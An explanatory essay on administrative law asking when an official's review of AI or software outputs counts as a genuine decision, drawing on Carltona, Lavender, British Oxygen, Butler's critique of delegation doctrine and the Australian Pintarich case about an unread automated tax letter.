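# When human review of AI outputs counts as a real decision in administrative law

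## Official decisions, software and judicial review

Administrative law governs how public authorities use their powers. Courts have long insisted that when a legislature gives a power to a particular person, that person must be the one who uses it. Software makes it harder to tell whether this has happened.

A benefits officer opens a disability claim and finds that a program has already recommended refusal and drafted a letter giving reasons. She can open the medical evidence, compare it with the draft and make up her own mind, or she can press "confirm" and go on to the next file. If she reviews the evidence and agrees with the program, the claimant gets the same letter as if she had only pressed "confirm", and the letter doesn't show whether she reviewed the evidence.

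### Whose power it is

The officer's power to refuse comes from a statute. Statutes usually give powers to a specified office-holder, such as a minister or a tax commissioner, rather than to the government at large, and that designation has legal weight. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) explained that a designated person who passes the decision to someone else has not taken it, and may avoid accountability that is properly theirs.

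A minister cannot personally decide millions of benefit claims. In English law, the Carltona doctrine, named after a 1943 case, lets a properly authorised officer in a department exercise the minister's power. Sales cautioned against assuming that the doctrine extends to automated systems. A statute that lets an office-holder delegate to a person also does not necessarily let them "delegate" to a program.

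Some legislatures have expressly allowed computers to make official decisions. In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the Secretary of State's decisions on a long list of benefits, so the program in the scene might lawfully have refused the claim by itself. Australia added a similar provision to its social security legislation in 2001. In *Use of automated decision-making by government*, Australia's Attorney-General's Department (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that they need express legislative authority whenever the system itself makes a decision under legislation.

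The law is less certain elsewhere. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, wrote in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) that nobody has yet answered whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function, and it has taken on a project to find out. New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject either. In April 2026 the New Zealand Law Commission announced, in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*, that it would examine the question at the justice minister's request.

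A department that could rely on a computer may still prefer to rely on a person. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took the position at the time that it made no automated decisions, that automation replaced only rules-based processing steps, and that decisions fell to the Secretary of State. Once a department takes that position, what its officers actually do with the file matters legally.

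### Rules, judgement and discretion

How much the officer's own thinking matters depends on what the statute leaves the officer to decide. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a rule that any applicant over 18 must receive a payment. The officer has nothing to weigh under that rule, and a program that reads the date of birth from an identity document should give the same answer as a careful person.

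Discretion is a power to choose whether or how to act in an individual case, for example whether to waive a debt because the debtor is ill. Evaluative questions are closely related. OPC's earlier guidance, *Automated decision making* (2025), mentions deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. The statute may set the consequence of the answer, but someone has to judge whether the standard is met.

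An official with discretion may follow a policy but may not refuse to listen to a case that falls outside it. Courts call such a refusal fettering, which means unlawfully restricting one's own discretion in advance. Sales noted that English courts increasingly value policies that officials apply consistently. Sales also thought that AI was not well adapted, as of November 2025, to evaluative judgements such as whether a person is of good character. That may change quickly, but a program can be very accurate and still not be the person to whom Parliament gave the power.

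### What a court can do about it

The claimant in the scene will often have a right of appeal to a tribunal, which can look at the medical evidence afresh and replace the officer's decision with its own. Judicial review is narrower, because the court checks whether the official acted lawfully, not whether the outcome was the best one. On Sales's summary, the court asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the official stayed within the legal limits of the power, whether the result was within the range open to a reasonable decision-maker and, in some cases, whether the decision was proportionate. The court can therefore leave a refusal in place even though it was mistaken on the evidence, and can quash one that any sensible officer would have made if the wrong person made it.

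Procedure matters as much as the grounds. In England and Wales a claimant must apply promptly and within three months, though the court can extend the time. Judges ordinarily hear no witnesses and order no disclosure. They rely instead on the duty of candour, which requires the authority to give the court a full account of the relevant facts. This works well enough when the parties agree on what happened and argue about the law. But whether the officer opened the medical evidence is a question of fact, and the answer is in the department's system logs and her memory. Sales suggested that courts may need to admit more expert evidence, and that where there are signs of a systemic fault they might require the authority to explain how its system works. The Law Commission said that judicial review "is not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions.

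If the claimant wins, the court usually sets the refusal aside and sends the claim back rather than awarding the benefit itself. The authority must then make a new, lawful decision, which may be another refusal. Judges have discretion to withhold a remedy, but according to Sales they seldom do so without good reason.

When public bodies use software, the same defect may affect thousands of other files. Sales thought courts might have to craft orders that do justice to the claimant without forcing a public body to scrap an expensive and generally effective system. Departments already raise this concern. Tomlinson and McGurk's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* describes a rare judicial review of rule-based automation in which the department argued that losing could disrupt a significant part of its operating model.

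### Triage, decision support and full automation

The barristers Lewin and Clapp (2026), in *Decision making machines?*, sort public bodies' use of these systems into triage, decision support and full automation.

Triage software sorts cases and picks out the ones that need attention. Since about 2022, Britain's benefits department has used a machine-learning tool of this kind on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the department trained the tool on past fraudulent claims. The tool gives each claimant a risk score, and staff review those above a threshold. A score alone does not cause a refusal, and Sales mentions triage that raises "red flags" for a human decision-maker as a use of AI that could respect the rule against fettering. Triage can still affect outcomes. According to Counsel, the department's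 own analyses found differences in both referrals and outcomes by age, nationality and reported illness. Sales gives the example of a Home Office tool whose risk ratings significantly affected the results of visa applications.

With full automation, the system produces the outcome and no official considers the individual case. South Africa did this with its Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020. The country's High Court found the automated vetting unconstitutional and invalid, and in August 2026 the government's appeal was awaiting a hearing (Wits University, *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026). Full automation raises serious legal problems, but they are easy to identify because nobody claims that an official weighed the case. A court can go straight to whether the legislature allowed the system and whether the system applies the law correctly.

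Decision support lies between these. The software gives an official a score, a recommendation or a draft, but the decision formally remains with the official, as in the example of the benefits officer. The Attorney-General's Department lists several very different working practices that fit this description. At one end, a computer extracts data from a system without analysing it and a person does the rest. Further along, a computer recommends a decision and the official signs it off with little or no analysis. A computer may also generate a pre-filled decision letter for a person to review and sign.

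Human review is an official's check of a software output before it takes effect, and is separate from judicial review. It is real if the official forms their own judgment, and nominal if they let the output through without examining it. The two look alike from outside, and in both cases the law starts by treating the official as the decision-maker, because the official holds the power and the letter carries their name or their minister's.

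That starting point can disadvantage the claimant. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. People have the right to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. As Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, these safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. If the officer's click counts as meaningful, the claimant loses these safeguards and must rely on ordinary appeal rights and judicial review. A department can therefore take its system outside Article 22C by having a person make the final decision, provided that person does enough, but it is difficult to say how much is enough.

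Under Australia's federal judicial review statute, courts treat something as a "decision" only if it is final or operative and determinative. A conclusion reached along the way generally does not count. A software recommendation to an officer looks like such a conclusion, even if it strongly influenced the outcome. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that some automated steps influence the final decision so heavily that they may warrant the same safeguards as full automation.

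### Why so much of the law is borrowed

Public bodies use these tools widely, but courts have seldom examined them. Tomlinson and McGurk report that the British government's transparency register lists more than a hundred examples, yet very few disputes over AI in administration have reached a full judicial decision. In *Public law litigation in the automated state*, the charity Public Law Project reports that it had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025, and it also criticises the lack of judicial scrutiny. Lawyers therefore reason from cases about other things, such as ministers who deferred to colleagues or officers who signed whatever their staff prepared.

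The kind of system matters even among cases that involve computers. Most automation in Australia's federal government is relatively simple and rules-based, according to the Attorney-General's Department, so an officer who doubts a result can, in principle, check it against the rule. A machine-learning system infers its answer from patterns in past data, and even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular output, in which case the officer has to judge a prediction without seeing what it rests on. A ruling about a formula may be a good guide to whether that officer was free to disagree, but a weaker guide to what she needed to know before agreeing.

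### Whether a decision exists, and whether it is lawful

Complaints about rubber-stamping tend to conflate whether a decision exists with whether it is lawful.

If the officer selected two hundred files and pressed "confirm" without opening any of them, perhaps nobody with the power to decide this claim ever reached a conclusion about it, and the letter reports a decision that no one made. The claim would then still be undecided. That may help this claimant, but the same reasoning would take the benefit away from anyone in the batch whose letter granted it. Sales also expects that courts will have to work out whether an automated system's output is itself a "decision" in the sense that the particular statute requires.

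The question of whether a decision is lawful arises once someone with the power to make it has reached a conclusion. An officer may have thought about a claim and refused it, but ignored the medical evidence or treated the recommendation as binding. She may have let someone without the power settle the outcome and only signed it herself (dictation), or passed the power on where no statute or recognised rule allowed it (unlawful delegation). In practice her refusal stands until a court or tribunal sets it aside, and the claimant has to challenge it in time. Lawyers sometimes call a badly flawed decision a "nullity", which blurs the line between an unlawful decision and no decision, but a person still decided in that case. A court may also find that a decision exists on quite thin facts and consider the quality of the officer's thinking when it assesses lawfulness.

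### Four conditions to test

Sales offered a rough test under which an official's use of AI assistance could be lawful if the official can show meaningful rather than token oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. A slightly more demanding hypothesis is that an official has really decided only if they had authority to depart from the output, information to judge it, time to consider the case, and a workload that left them that time.

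In the scene, the officer lacks authority if she thinks the claimant qualifies but the system will accept only a refusal. She lacks information if she can see the recommendation and the draft reasons but not the medical evidence, or if she does not know how often the program gets such claims wrong. She takes too little time if she confirms the refusal twenty seconds after opening a file that takes ten minutes to read. Her workload is too heavy if her manager expects two hundred files by the end of the day, so that she can read one properly only by neglecting the rest.

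All four conditions concern what the officer was able to do. An officer who had everything she needed might still approve the refusal uncritically, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The conditions would then be necessary but not sufficient. They would not even be necessary if courts uphold decisions where one of them was plainly missing.

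## Deciding under a colleague's veto or a fixed policy

Ministers let other people's views determine their decisions long before they could defer to software. Two English cases from 1970 show how far the law allows this. In the first, a minister who was free to decide for himself lost because he always deferred to a colleague. In the second, a minister won even though his department had applied the same cut-off to every applicant.

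### The housing minister and the farmland

H Lavender & Son wanted permission to extract minerals from farmland. The decision lay with the Minister of Housing and Local Government, whose policy was to refuse such requests if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The Minister of Agriculture did object, so the housing minister refused permission, and the company went to court.

The judge in *Lavender v Minister of Housing* accepted that the housing minister could have a policy and could ask for another minister's opinion. But the court found that the housing minister had "in effect inhibited himself from exercising a proper discretion" (Butler 2025, *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*). His policy had removed every material consideration except the other minister's objection. He would have refused even if the company had shown that builders badly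 needed the gravel or that it would restore the land afterwards.

Butler calls this fault fettering because the minister's policy had tied his discretion in advance. Lawyers can also call it dictation, because someone without the power to decide settled the outcome. Sales cites *Lavender* for the point that an official may take advice so long as the adviser does not dictate the decision. Both descriptions fit because the housing minister had made it his own rule to follow the agriculture minister, who could therefore settle the outcome without giving an order.

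Delegation is a separate idea that means passing on the power itself. The housing minister never delegated his power, but his policy had much the same effect.

*Lavender* also suggests that having authority, information, time and a manageable workload is not enough for a real decision. The housing minister had full authority to overrule the objection, and the case did not concern missing information or a shortage of time. He lost because he had given up using that authority.

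### The £25 rule

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* in 1970 (it is often cited as 1971). A 1966 Act provided that the Board of Trade "may" pay businesses a grant towards new plant, normally 20 per cent of the cost. The Board decided not to pay on any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, so the rule potentially cost it over £800,000. The company argued that the Board could not make such a rule for itself.

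Lord Reid gave the main speech, and three of the other four judges simply agreed with it. He found that Parliament had given the Board discretion without guidance on when to use it, so nobody had a right to a grant. The Board could exclude whole categories of spending for reasons of policy or good administration, provided it acted in good faith and not so unreasonably that it could not have genuinely exercised its discretion.

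The company relied on a 1919 judgment in which Lord Justice Bankes contrasted a tribunal that announces a policy but will depart from it in an exceptional case with one that resolves never to hear a certain kind of application. Lord Reid agreed that an official must not refuse to listen, but saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He said a department that had handled many similar applications would probably have developed "a policy so precise that it could well be called a rule". He accepted this if the department was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", though it did not have to hold a hearing. The Board's officers had considered everything British Oxygen put to them, and he expected them to go on doing so.

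This duty is modest, because the Board did not have to search for exceptional cases and could still say no. Another of the judges, Viscount Dilhorne, doubted whether it needed to do even this much. He thought it "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" for the Board to consider applications that were bound to fail under its policy, although applicants could still argue for a change of policy. He has a point when an applicant can say only that its cylinders cost £20. But some applicants will have facts that the department never thought of when it made the policy, and it can't tell which ones until it reads what they send.

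The Board and the housing minister both applied a firm rule, but the Board had set its own test and could hear an argument that £25 was the wrong figure or the wrong test for bulk purchases. The housing minister's test was the agriculture minister's opinion, so his policy would have required him to refuse even if the company had convinced him that the agriculture minister was mistaken.

### Adopting a view and obeying it

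Officials take advice every day and would get little done if they could not lawfully follow it. In Australia, an official may adopt someone else's view after weighing it. Lawyers there usually cite two High Court decisions for this rule, *Ansett v Commonwealth* (1977) and *Bread Manufacturers v Evans* (1981). In both, the outside view came from the government or a minister, and an official may find such a view hard to resist.

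An official who weighs another person's recommendation against the rest of the evidence and concludes that it is right has adopted it, even if she gives it more weight than anything else or has agreed with the same adviser a hundred times. She is obeying if the recommendation would have settled the matter whatever else was in the file, so that she would have signed the opposite one just as readily on the same evidence.

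This test depends on a decision the official never had to make, so a court has to work from outward signs. *Hot Holdings v Creasy* (2002) suggests what convincing signs look like. A minister in Western Australia had to choose between competing applicants for an exploration licence. The High Court of Australia recorded that his department sent him a minute discussing the parties' submissions and recommending one of the applicants. He considered it for six weeks and met a senior official twice to discuss it. The litigation was about bias, not dictation, but few people would say that this minister merely obeyed. By contrast, Sales cites a 1992 case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice.

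Courts can also look at how often officials disagree. *New College London* concerned the confirmation that a college gives an overseas student it has accepted, which the student uses to apply for a visa. The college argued that the Home Secretary had in effect given colleges the power to admit people to the country. According to Butler, the Supreme Court rejected this partly because officials had refused a significant number of applicants who held a confirmation. The confirmation was "strong but not conclusive evidence".

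The same kind of figure would be useful for software, but harder to interpret. If officers depart from a program's recommendation in one case in a thousand, they may be approving its recommendations without scrutiny, or the program may be right nearly every time. To tell which, a court would need to know what the officers did in the cases where the program was wrong.

### Civil servants who act as the minister

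The Carltona doctrine lets authorised officials use a minister's power. It comes from a case in which the Court of Appeal upheld a requisition order that an assistant secretary at the Ministry of Works and Planning had made on behalf of the Commissioners of Works. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and that ministers are constitutionally responsible for those functions.

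Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", and that the official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. When a benefits officer with proper authority refuses a claim, the Secretary of State has refused it. People often call this delegation, but strictly it is not, because the minister transfers no power to the official.

English courts have extended the principle to the agencies that carry out departments' work, including the one that ran the motorways, because ministers remain answerable for them. They have not extended it to prison governors. In *Bourgass* (2015), the Supreme Court held that governors could not use the Secretary of State's power to keep a prisoner segregated for more than 72 hours. A governor holds a separate office with its own responsibilities, and the Secretary of State's involvement was meant to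 protect the prisoner.

Parliament can also require a minister's personal attention. In *Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the power to detain Gerry Adams without trial in 1973 belonged to the Secretary of State personally. The judges relied mainly on the legislation's wording but also noted that the Secretary of State could have handled the number of cases.

The reasoning in these cases supports arguments both for and against treating a program as a minister's alter ego. A minister answers to Parliament for the department's software as well as its clerks, and departments buy software to cope with the volume of work that Lord Greene emphasised. But judges have described the official who acts for the minister as suitably senior, or properly qualified to make the judgment, and a program has neither rank nor qualifications. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*,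 is sceptical, arguing that public law by default places responsibility for a statutory power on a human being who bears political and social responsibility for its use.

Sales thought that AI used as an aid by "an active human decision-taker" might raise no significant issue about the legal power to decide. He was more doubtful where a person only supervises the system and takes no part in individual decisions. A benefits officer who confirms two hundred refusals without reading them formally takes part in each decision but is not an active decision-taker.

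### Butler's case against the delegation doctrine

Oliver Butler argues that the rules on delegation are badly suited to algorithms. He is mainly concerned with the choices that shape a system before any official sees its output, such as which data to train it on and whether to accept more false positives in return for fewer false negatives.

Judges look for whoever made the final decision. In a 1990s deportation case, the House of Lords allowed immigration officials to make the initial decision to deport, partly because the Secretary of State would review the case before signing the order. One judge accepted that the initial decision created momentum that might be difficult to reverse. Butler argues that, on this approach, a department can let software heavily influence a result as long as an official makes the final decision. A fully automated system is open to legal challenge even if the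 minister personally settled every detail of its design.

Second, judges tend to assume that an office-holder can delegate either all of a power or none of it. If there are too many cases for one person to decide, they usually infer that Parliament allowed delegation. Departments tend to automate these high-volume decisions, so the few important design choices get delegated too, even though a senior official could easily make them in person.

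Butler finds a better model in *Noon v Matthews* (2014), a case about the Conservators who manage the River Cam in Cambridge. The High Court held that the Conservators themselves had to set the policy on prosecuting unlawful punt operators, but could leave individual prosecutions to their river manager. If judges applied the same division to software, senior officials would have to settle the important design choices and could leave individual cases to others, perhaps even to the system. Butler doubts that judges will do this, since higher courts have given little weight to how serious a decision is. The Court of Appeal once held that a minister did not have to approve breath-testing equipment personally, although its accuracy mattered to every motorist.

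Third, *Carltona* applies broadly within government but probably does not extend to private contractors, who build much of the software. A department using a contractor's system therefore has a reason to have an official sign off at the end, and Butler sees little to guarantee that the official will do more than rubber-stamp the output.

Butler describes a case in which a government department relied on a contractor's output. After a television investigation in 2014 into cheating in an English-language test, the Home Office required the test provider to identify the cheats. The provider's voice-recognition algorithm flagged 97 per cent of 58,000 results as fraudulent, a figure Butler calls implausibly high. The Home Office relied on the results to withdraw thousands of student visas. It kept the power to withdraw them throughout.

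Butler's argument is strongest on who designed the system and less complete on who decided the individual case, because delegation is not the only rule available. The housing minister in *Lavender* also kept the last word, and the court still looked behind his decision, but he had a policy that the judge could examine. An officer who has drifted into agreeing with a program leaves no such document. Sinclair (2025), writing about data protection claims in *Struggling to combat the code*, considers it "virtually impossible" for a claimant to disprove a government body's statement that a person exercised meaningful oversight. A claimant who alleges that software dictated the decision would face much the same gap in evidence. Butler calls the necessary changes a tall order for judges, and looks to legislation, transparency requirements and better procurement.

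### Advice, policy or command

The legal scholar Marion Oswald described three faults that staff might commit by relying unthinkingly on an algorithm, in a 2018 passage that Zerilli quotes in slides on algorithms and public law. They might be fettering their discretion if the algorithm was built in-house, or illegally delegating the decision if an outside company built or runs it. They might also have predetermined the decision by surrendering their own judgment. The list is useful, but the first two labels depend on who supplied the software, which makes no difference to the claimant. A department that buys a model and retrains it on its own records would fall somewhere between them.

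A department will usually prefer to call a recommendation advice, since the law lets officials take advice freely. But the minister in *Hot Holdings* could call in an official and ask about the basis for the recommendation, which isn't possible with a bare score. A score may also be harder to reject than a colleague's opinion. Butler notes that an official with no other evidence will find it easier to justify agreeing with an expert or an algorithm than disagreeing.

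A rules-based program looks more like a policy. Williams (2021) explains in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that programmers control the exact "if–then" rules of such a program, whereas a machine-learning algorithm builds a mathematical model from data. A department could print out the rules and invite objections, as the Board of Trade could with its £25 limit. British Oxygen knew that its cylinders were about £5 too cheap and could argue about whether that should matter. A claimant with a risk score of 82 doesn't know what she would have to say to change an official's mind. It is also unclear whether the department has adopted the model's contents as the Board adopted its limit. Butler cites researchers who point out that neither ministers nor their civil servants choose a model's training data or settings.

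A department could instead adopt a policy about the score, for example to refuse anyone above 80 unless they have something new to say. This would have the form of the policy in *British Oxygen*, but it might work like the one in *Lavender*. The department would choose the threshold, but each applicant's score would come from elsewhere, just as the objection in *Lavender* came from the agriculture minister. On the reasoning in the two cases, the policy is lawful only if the officer can read the new material and weigh it against the score. If she doesn't know what the score already takes into account, she may be willing to listen and still not know how much weight to give the new material.

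The third possibility, that a recommendation is another decider's command, seems the least natural. Software holds no office and has no authority to command anyone, whereas the agriculture minister was a member of the government with a legitimate interest in farmland. But the absence of a person giving commands is not a safe reason to rule out dictation, since the agriculture minister gave no command either. An English court in 1921 also objected to putting a decision into the hands of a third party "not possessed of statutory or constitutional authority", and a program has less authority than any third party.

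When software seems to bind an official, a person has usually made it binding. Australia's aged care assessors cannot change their algorithm's result, and US immigration officers have worked with a detention tool whose settings other people chose. The ground of legal challenge then depends on who holds the power. If the statute gives it to the officer, a manager who tells her to follow the score is dictating her decision. If she acts as the minister under *Carltona*, the department's instruction is in effect the minister's own policy, and the better challenge is that the minister has fettered the discretion.

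### Sales on fettering by software

Sales regards unthinking reliance on an algorithm as an immediate concern wherever an official has discretion. He suggested in his November 2025 lecture that it may be unlawful to adopt a system that the person who holds the power does not oversee, and that the rule against fettering may confine AI to helping that person decide. He also applied Lord Reid's point about people with "something new to say" to software, since someone may always have relevant circumstances that the algorithm was not trained for, and the official must not refuse to consider them. Sales wanted departments to work out when staff should override a forecast, to reduce the risk of "judgmental atrophy".

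Part of his worry is that automated systems apply rigid criteria uniformly. That describes a rules-based program better than a language model, which can read an unexpected letter from a claimant's doctor and take account of it. As models improve, a department will find it easier to show that its system considers individual circumstances, but if an official holds the power, the department will still have to show that the official considered them.

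In his lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025) explained that English judges developed public law around individual human administrators, not the state as a single legal actor. They later adapted it to large bureaucracies, which gives him some hope that they can adapt it again to automated governance, though he expects it to be harder this time.

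He also described a case in which the government had simplified the rule itself to suit the computer. Universal Credit falls as a claimant's earnings rise, and the regulations counted wages in the monthly period in which they arrived. If a payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, two salaries could be counted in one period, which sharply reduced the claimant's benefit. The government argued that the automated calculation for millions of people needed a simple input. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the arrangement was irrational.

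The system in *Johnson* was simple automation. It used no machine learning, and no official had any discretion to fetter. The claimants had to challenge the regulations themselves, and they won only because the court found that no reasonable decision-maker could have justified the result.

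## The tax letter its sender had not read (Pintarich, Australia 2018)

The Australian Taxation Office sent the taxpayer Joseph Pintarich a letter that appeared to waive more than $300,000 of interest, but the officer responsible had never read it. Pintarich's case depended on whether anyone had made a decision at all. In *Lavender* and *British Oxygen*, nobody doubted that the minister had decided something, and the judges only had to ask whether he had done so lawfully.

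### The debt, the phone call and the letter

Pintarich had failed to file four years of tax returns on time. In November 2014, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Tax Office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 of this was tax and about $335,000 was the general interest charge, which builds up on overdue tax. The Tax Office cannot stop the charge from accruing but can waive ("remit") it. The statute gives this power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who must normally be satisfied that there are grounds for a waiver, such as special circumstances that make it fair and reasonable. The Tax Ombudsman's *In the interest of fairness* (2026) explains that a taxpayer who disagrees with the outcome cannot ask a tribunal or court to reconsider the merits. Judicial review was therefore the natural route for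 Pintarich.

Pintarich's accountant asked for a full waiver. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart with authority to act in a Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano asked about Pintarich's long divorce litigation, which had supposedly delayed the returns, and received answers. In early December the two men spoke by phone and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February, "it will all be over and done with". Celantano's note of the call recorded that the Tax Office wanted the tax itself paid in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". Pintarich asked him to "put it in writing so I can take it to the bank".

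Celantano then entered some details into a computer template, one of "hundreds" available to him. The system generated a letter over the Deputy Commissioner's printed name and sent it from another location. In the letter, the Tax Office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that it said included estimated interest up to that date. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax and about $318,000 less than the whole debt. Celantano had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. According to Lian's *'Fulsome survey of facts and evidence' required*, the Tax Office later said that the system did not let him view or alter the letter before it went out.

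ANZ Bank relied on the letter in lending Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date. When his accountant queried the remaining balance in February, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the waiver request. In April he recommended refusing most of it and passed the file to a senior colleague, because he believed he could not waive more than $75,000. That figure came from an internal policy, and his legal authority had no limit.

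The Tax Office refused the waiver in May 2015 and told Pintarich in August that the December letter had been "issued in error". In May 2016, after a new request, it waived part of the interest and conceded that it had "erroneously advised" him.

Pintarich challenged this last decision even though it was partly in his favour. He argued that the Deputy Commissioner had already waived the interest in December 2014 and could not use the power again to take the waiver back. Both sides accepted that he would win if the Deputy Commissioner had made that December decision.

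### Why the majority found no decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), Justice Tracey of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the claim. In his view, a letter might be evidence of a decision but could not itself be the decision. A decision required someone to consider the request and the reasons for it, and nobody had. He also thought the payout figure covered only the tax and the interest that would accrue between December and the end of January.

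Pintarich appealed to three judges. Unlike Tracey, all three thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear both the tax and the interest, but he still lost by two to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington took their test from *Semunigus*, a refugee case. In June 1998 a tribunal member signed his decision and handed it to registry staff. The applicant's adviser sent in more submissions later that day, and the court had to decide whether they were too late. Justice Finn held that they were. He said that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act that makes it final. The judges who heard the appeal in 2000 all accepted this description but disagreed about how it applied to the facts.

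The dispute in *Semunigus* was about the outward act, since nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the case. In *Pintarich* there was an outward act, but the thinking behind it was in doubt. Moshinsky and Derrington acknowledged the difference but saw no reason not to apply Finn's description of a decision to a waiver of interest. They required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that ...".

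Tracey's findings of fact, which Pintarich did not challenge, then settled the matter. Celantano had not considered whether to waive the interest and did not think he was allowed to. He had decided to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay, but the majority treated that as a separate question. He also kept working on the waiver request for months afterwards, which was consistent with his evidence.

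Celantano's position fits the four conditions awkwardly. He had the legal authority to waive the interest but didn't know it. He had the information he had asked for about Pintarich, but apparently could not see the document the computer was about to send. None of the judges suggested that he was short of time. The majority considered what he had done rather than what he could have done, so an officer with perfect working conditions who never made a decision on the waiver would have produced the same result.

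The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters. They thought the circumstances "quite unusual" and expected that an agency wanting to disown a letter would usually need evidence that nobody had reached the conclusion in it. At the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue contract or estoppel, a rule that can hold someone to a statement another person has relied on. He did, but all three refused permission because the Deputy Commissioner might have called different evidence if Pintarich had raised them at trial.

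### Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr agreed that a decision usually involves a mental process, but not that it always must. He pointed out that most judgments defining a decision come from cases where the court is separating valid decisions from defective ones. In *Pintarich*, the court had to identify the minimum that valid and defective decisions have in common. He proposed asking whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the outward act "would be understood by the world at large as being a decision".

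On that approach Pintarich should have won. Celantano had the authority to decide, the Tax Office had given him the request, and he meant to send a letter about it. Nothing alerted Pintarich to the mistake. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. He also noted that a court's order is still an order even if it doesn't say what the judge intended, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips. He did set a limit, saying that people could safely ignore a tax demand issued by a dog catcher.

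Kerr worried that the majority's test would let officials renounce a decision after sending it, just by saying they had been thinking something else. He found it artificial that the Tax Office stood by the part of the letter that gave Pintarich time to pay while disowning the part about interest. He was also concerned that the bank, which was not a party to the case, might have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

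He noted that departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and that some statutes expressly allowed it. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote, because people might now play no part in some decisions. He therefore doubted the majority's view that such a mismatch was "unlikely to arise very often".

Kerr's reasoning about mismatches is easier to accept than his reasoning about technology, and neither depends on the other. Celantano had considered Pintarich's request and settled on a way to handle it, and the letter misreported his conclusion. Kerr could find a decision on those facts without discussing machines. Saying that an output can be an official's decision when no official thought about the case is a larger step, and Kerr did not need to take it to decide the appeal.

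### What kind of system this was

The software in *Pintarich* was a mail-merge template that didn't evaluate the request or recommend an answer. The Tax Office later published a "decision impact statement", a public notice of how it understands a judgment. According to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, the Tax Office maintained that the case had not involved "intelligent" decision-making systems and set no wider principle about them.

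The majority's test concerns what happened in the official's mind, so it applies in the same way whether the unread letter came from a template or a language model. The practical problem is probably worse with a language model. A template has fixed wording, so a department can find a bad sentence once and remove it from every future letter, as the Tax Office did after the case. Generated letters can differ every time, so someone would have to read each one to be sure it matched what the officer had concluded.

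### Clicking "approve" on an unread refusal

Suppose the benefits officer from the opening example clicks "approve" on a refusal that an AI system has drafted, and does not read it.

If she misunderstood what she was approving, the case is close to *Pintarich*. For example, she may have decided to grant the claim and assumed that the draft did so. On the majority's view she has not refused the claim, because she never reached that conclusion, and she has not granted it either, because she never expressed the conclusion she did reach. The claim is still undecided, though both she and the claimant believe it has been dealt with. On Kerr's view she has refused it by mistake.

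More often the officer will know that the draft is a refusal and be content for it to go out. Her department would argue that she has reached a conclusion, if a hasty one. Finn's description of a decision doesn't require much thought, or good thought. Tracey's was stricter and required the decision-maker to consider the application and the reasons for it. Moshinsky and Derrington relied on Tracey's findings but didn't have to say how little thought would be enough, because Celantano had not considered the waiver at all.

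An officer who sees the claimant's name and the word "refuse", and agrees, has therefore probably made a decision under the majority's test, but one who confirms a batch of unopened files may not have. Even if a court found that there was a decision, it could then ask how much thought the officer had given it, as Australian judges have done in visa cancellation cases.

AI drafting also makes it harder to tell when an officer has not thought about a decision. Tracey could work out what Celantano had been thinking from his phone notes and later emails, and the letter contained no reasons for a waiver. A language model can produce a refusal that discusses the claimant's medical evidence paragraph by paragraph, and a judge would naturally take those reasons for the officer's own. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) raises the concern that generative AI may supply plausible rationales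 that people rubber-stamp to raise their measured productivity.

On Kerr's view, the refusal is a decision whatever the officer was thinking. She was authorised to send it, she sent it in the ordinary course of her work, and anybody would take it for a refusal. A court could then examine how she made it and set it aside, for example because she had ignored the medical evidence. In *SCHUFA*, a later data protection case, the EU's highest court went further in one respect by treating a credit score as itself a decision where lenders drew strongly on it.

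### Whom each view protects

When the letter is favourable to the recipient, the majority's view lets the authority go back on a waiver or a grant by proving that no official had reached that conclusion. The recipient then bears the loss, even if he has borrowed money in the meantime. Kerr's view protects him and others who relied on the letter.

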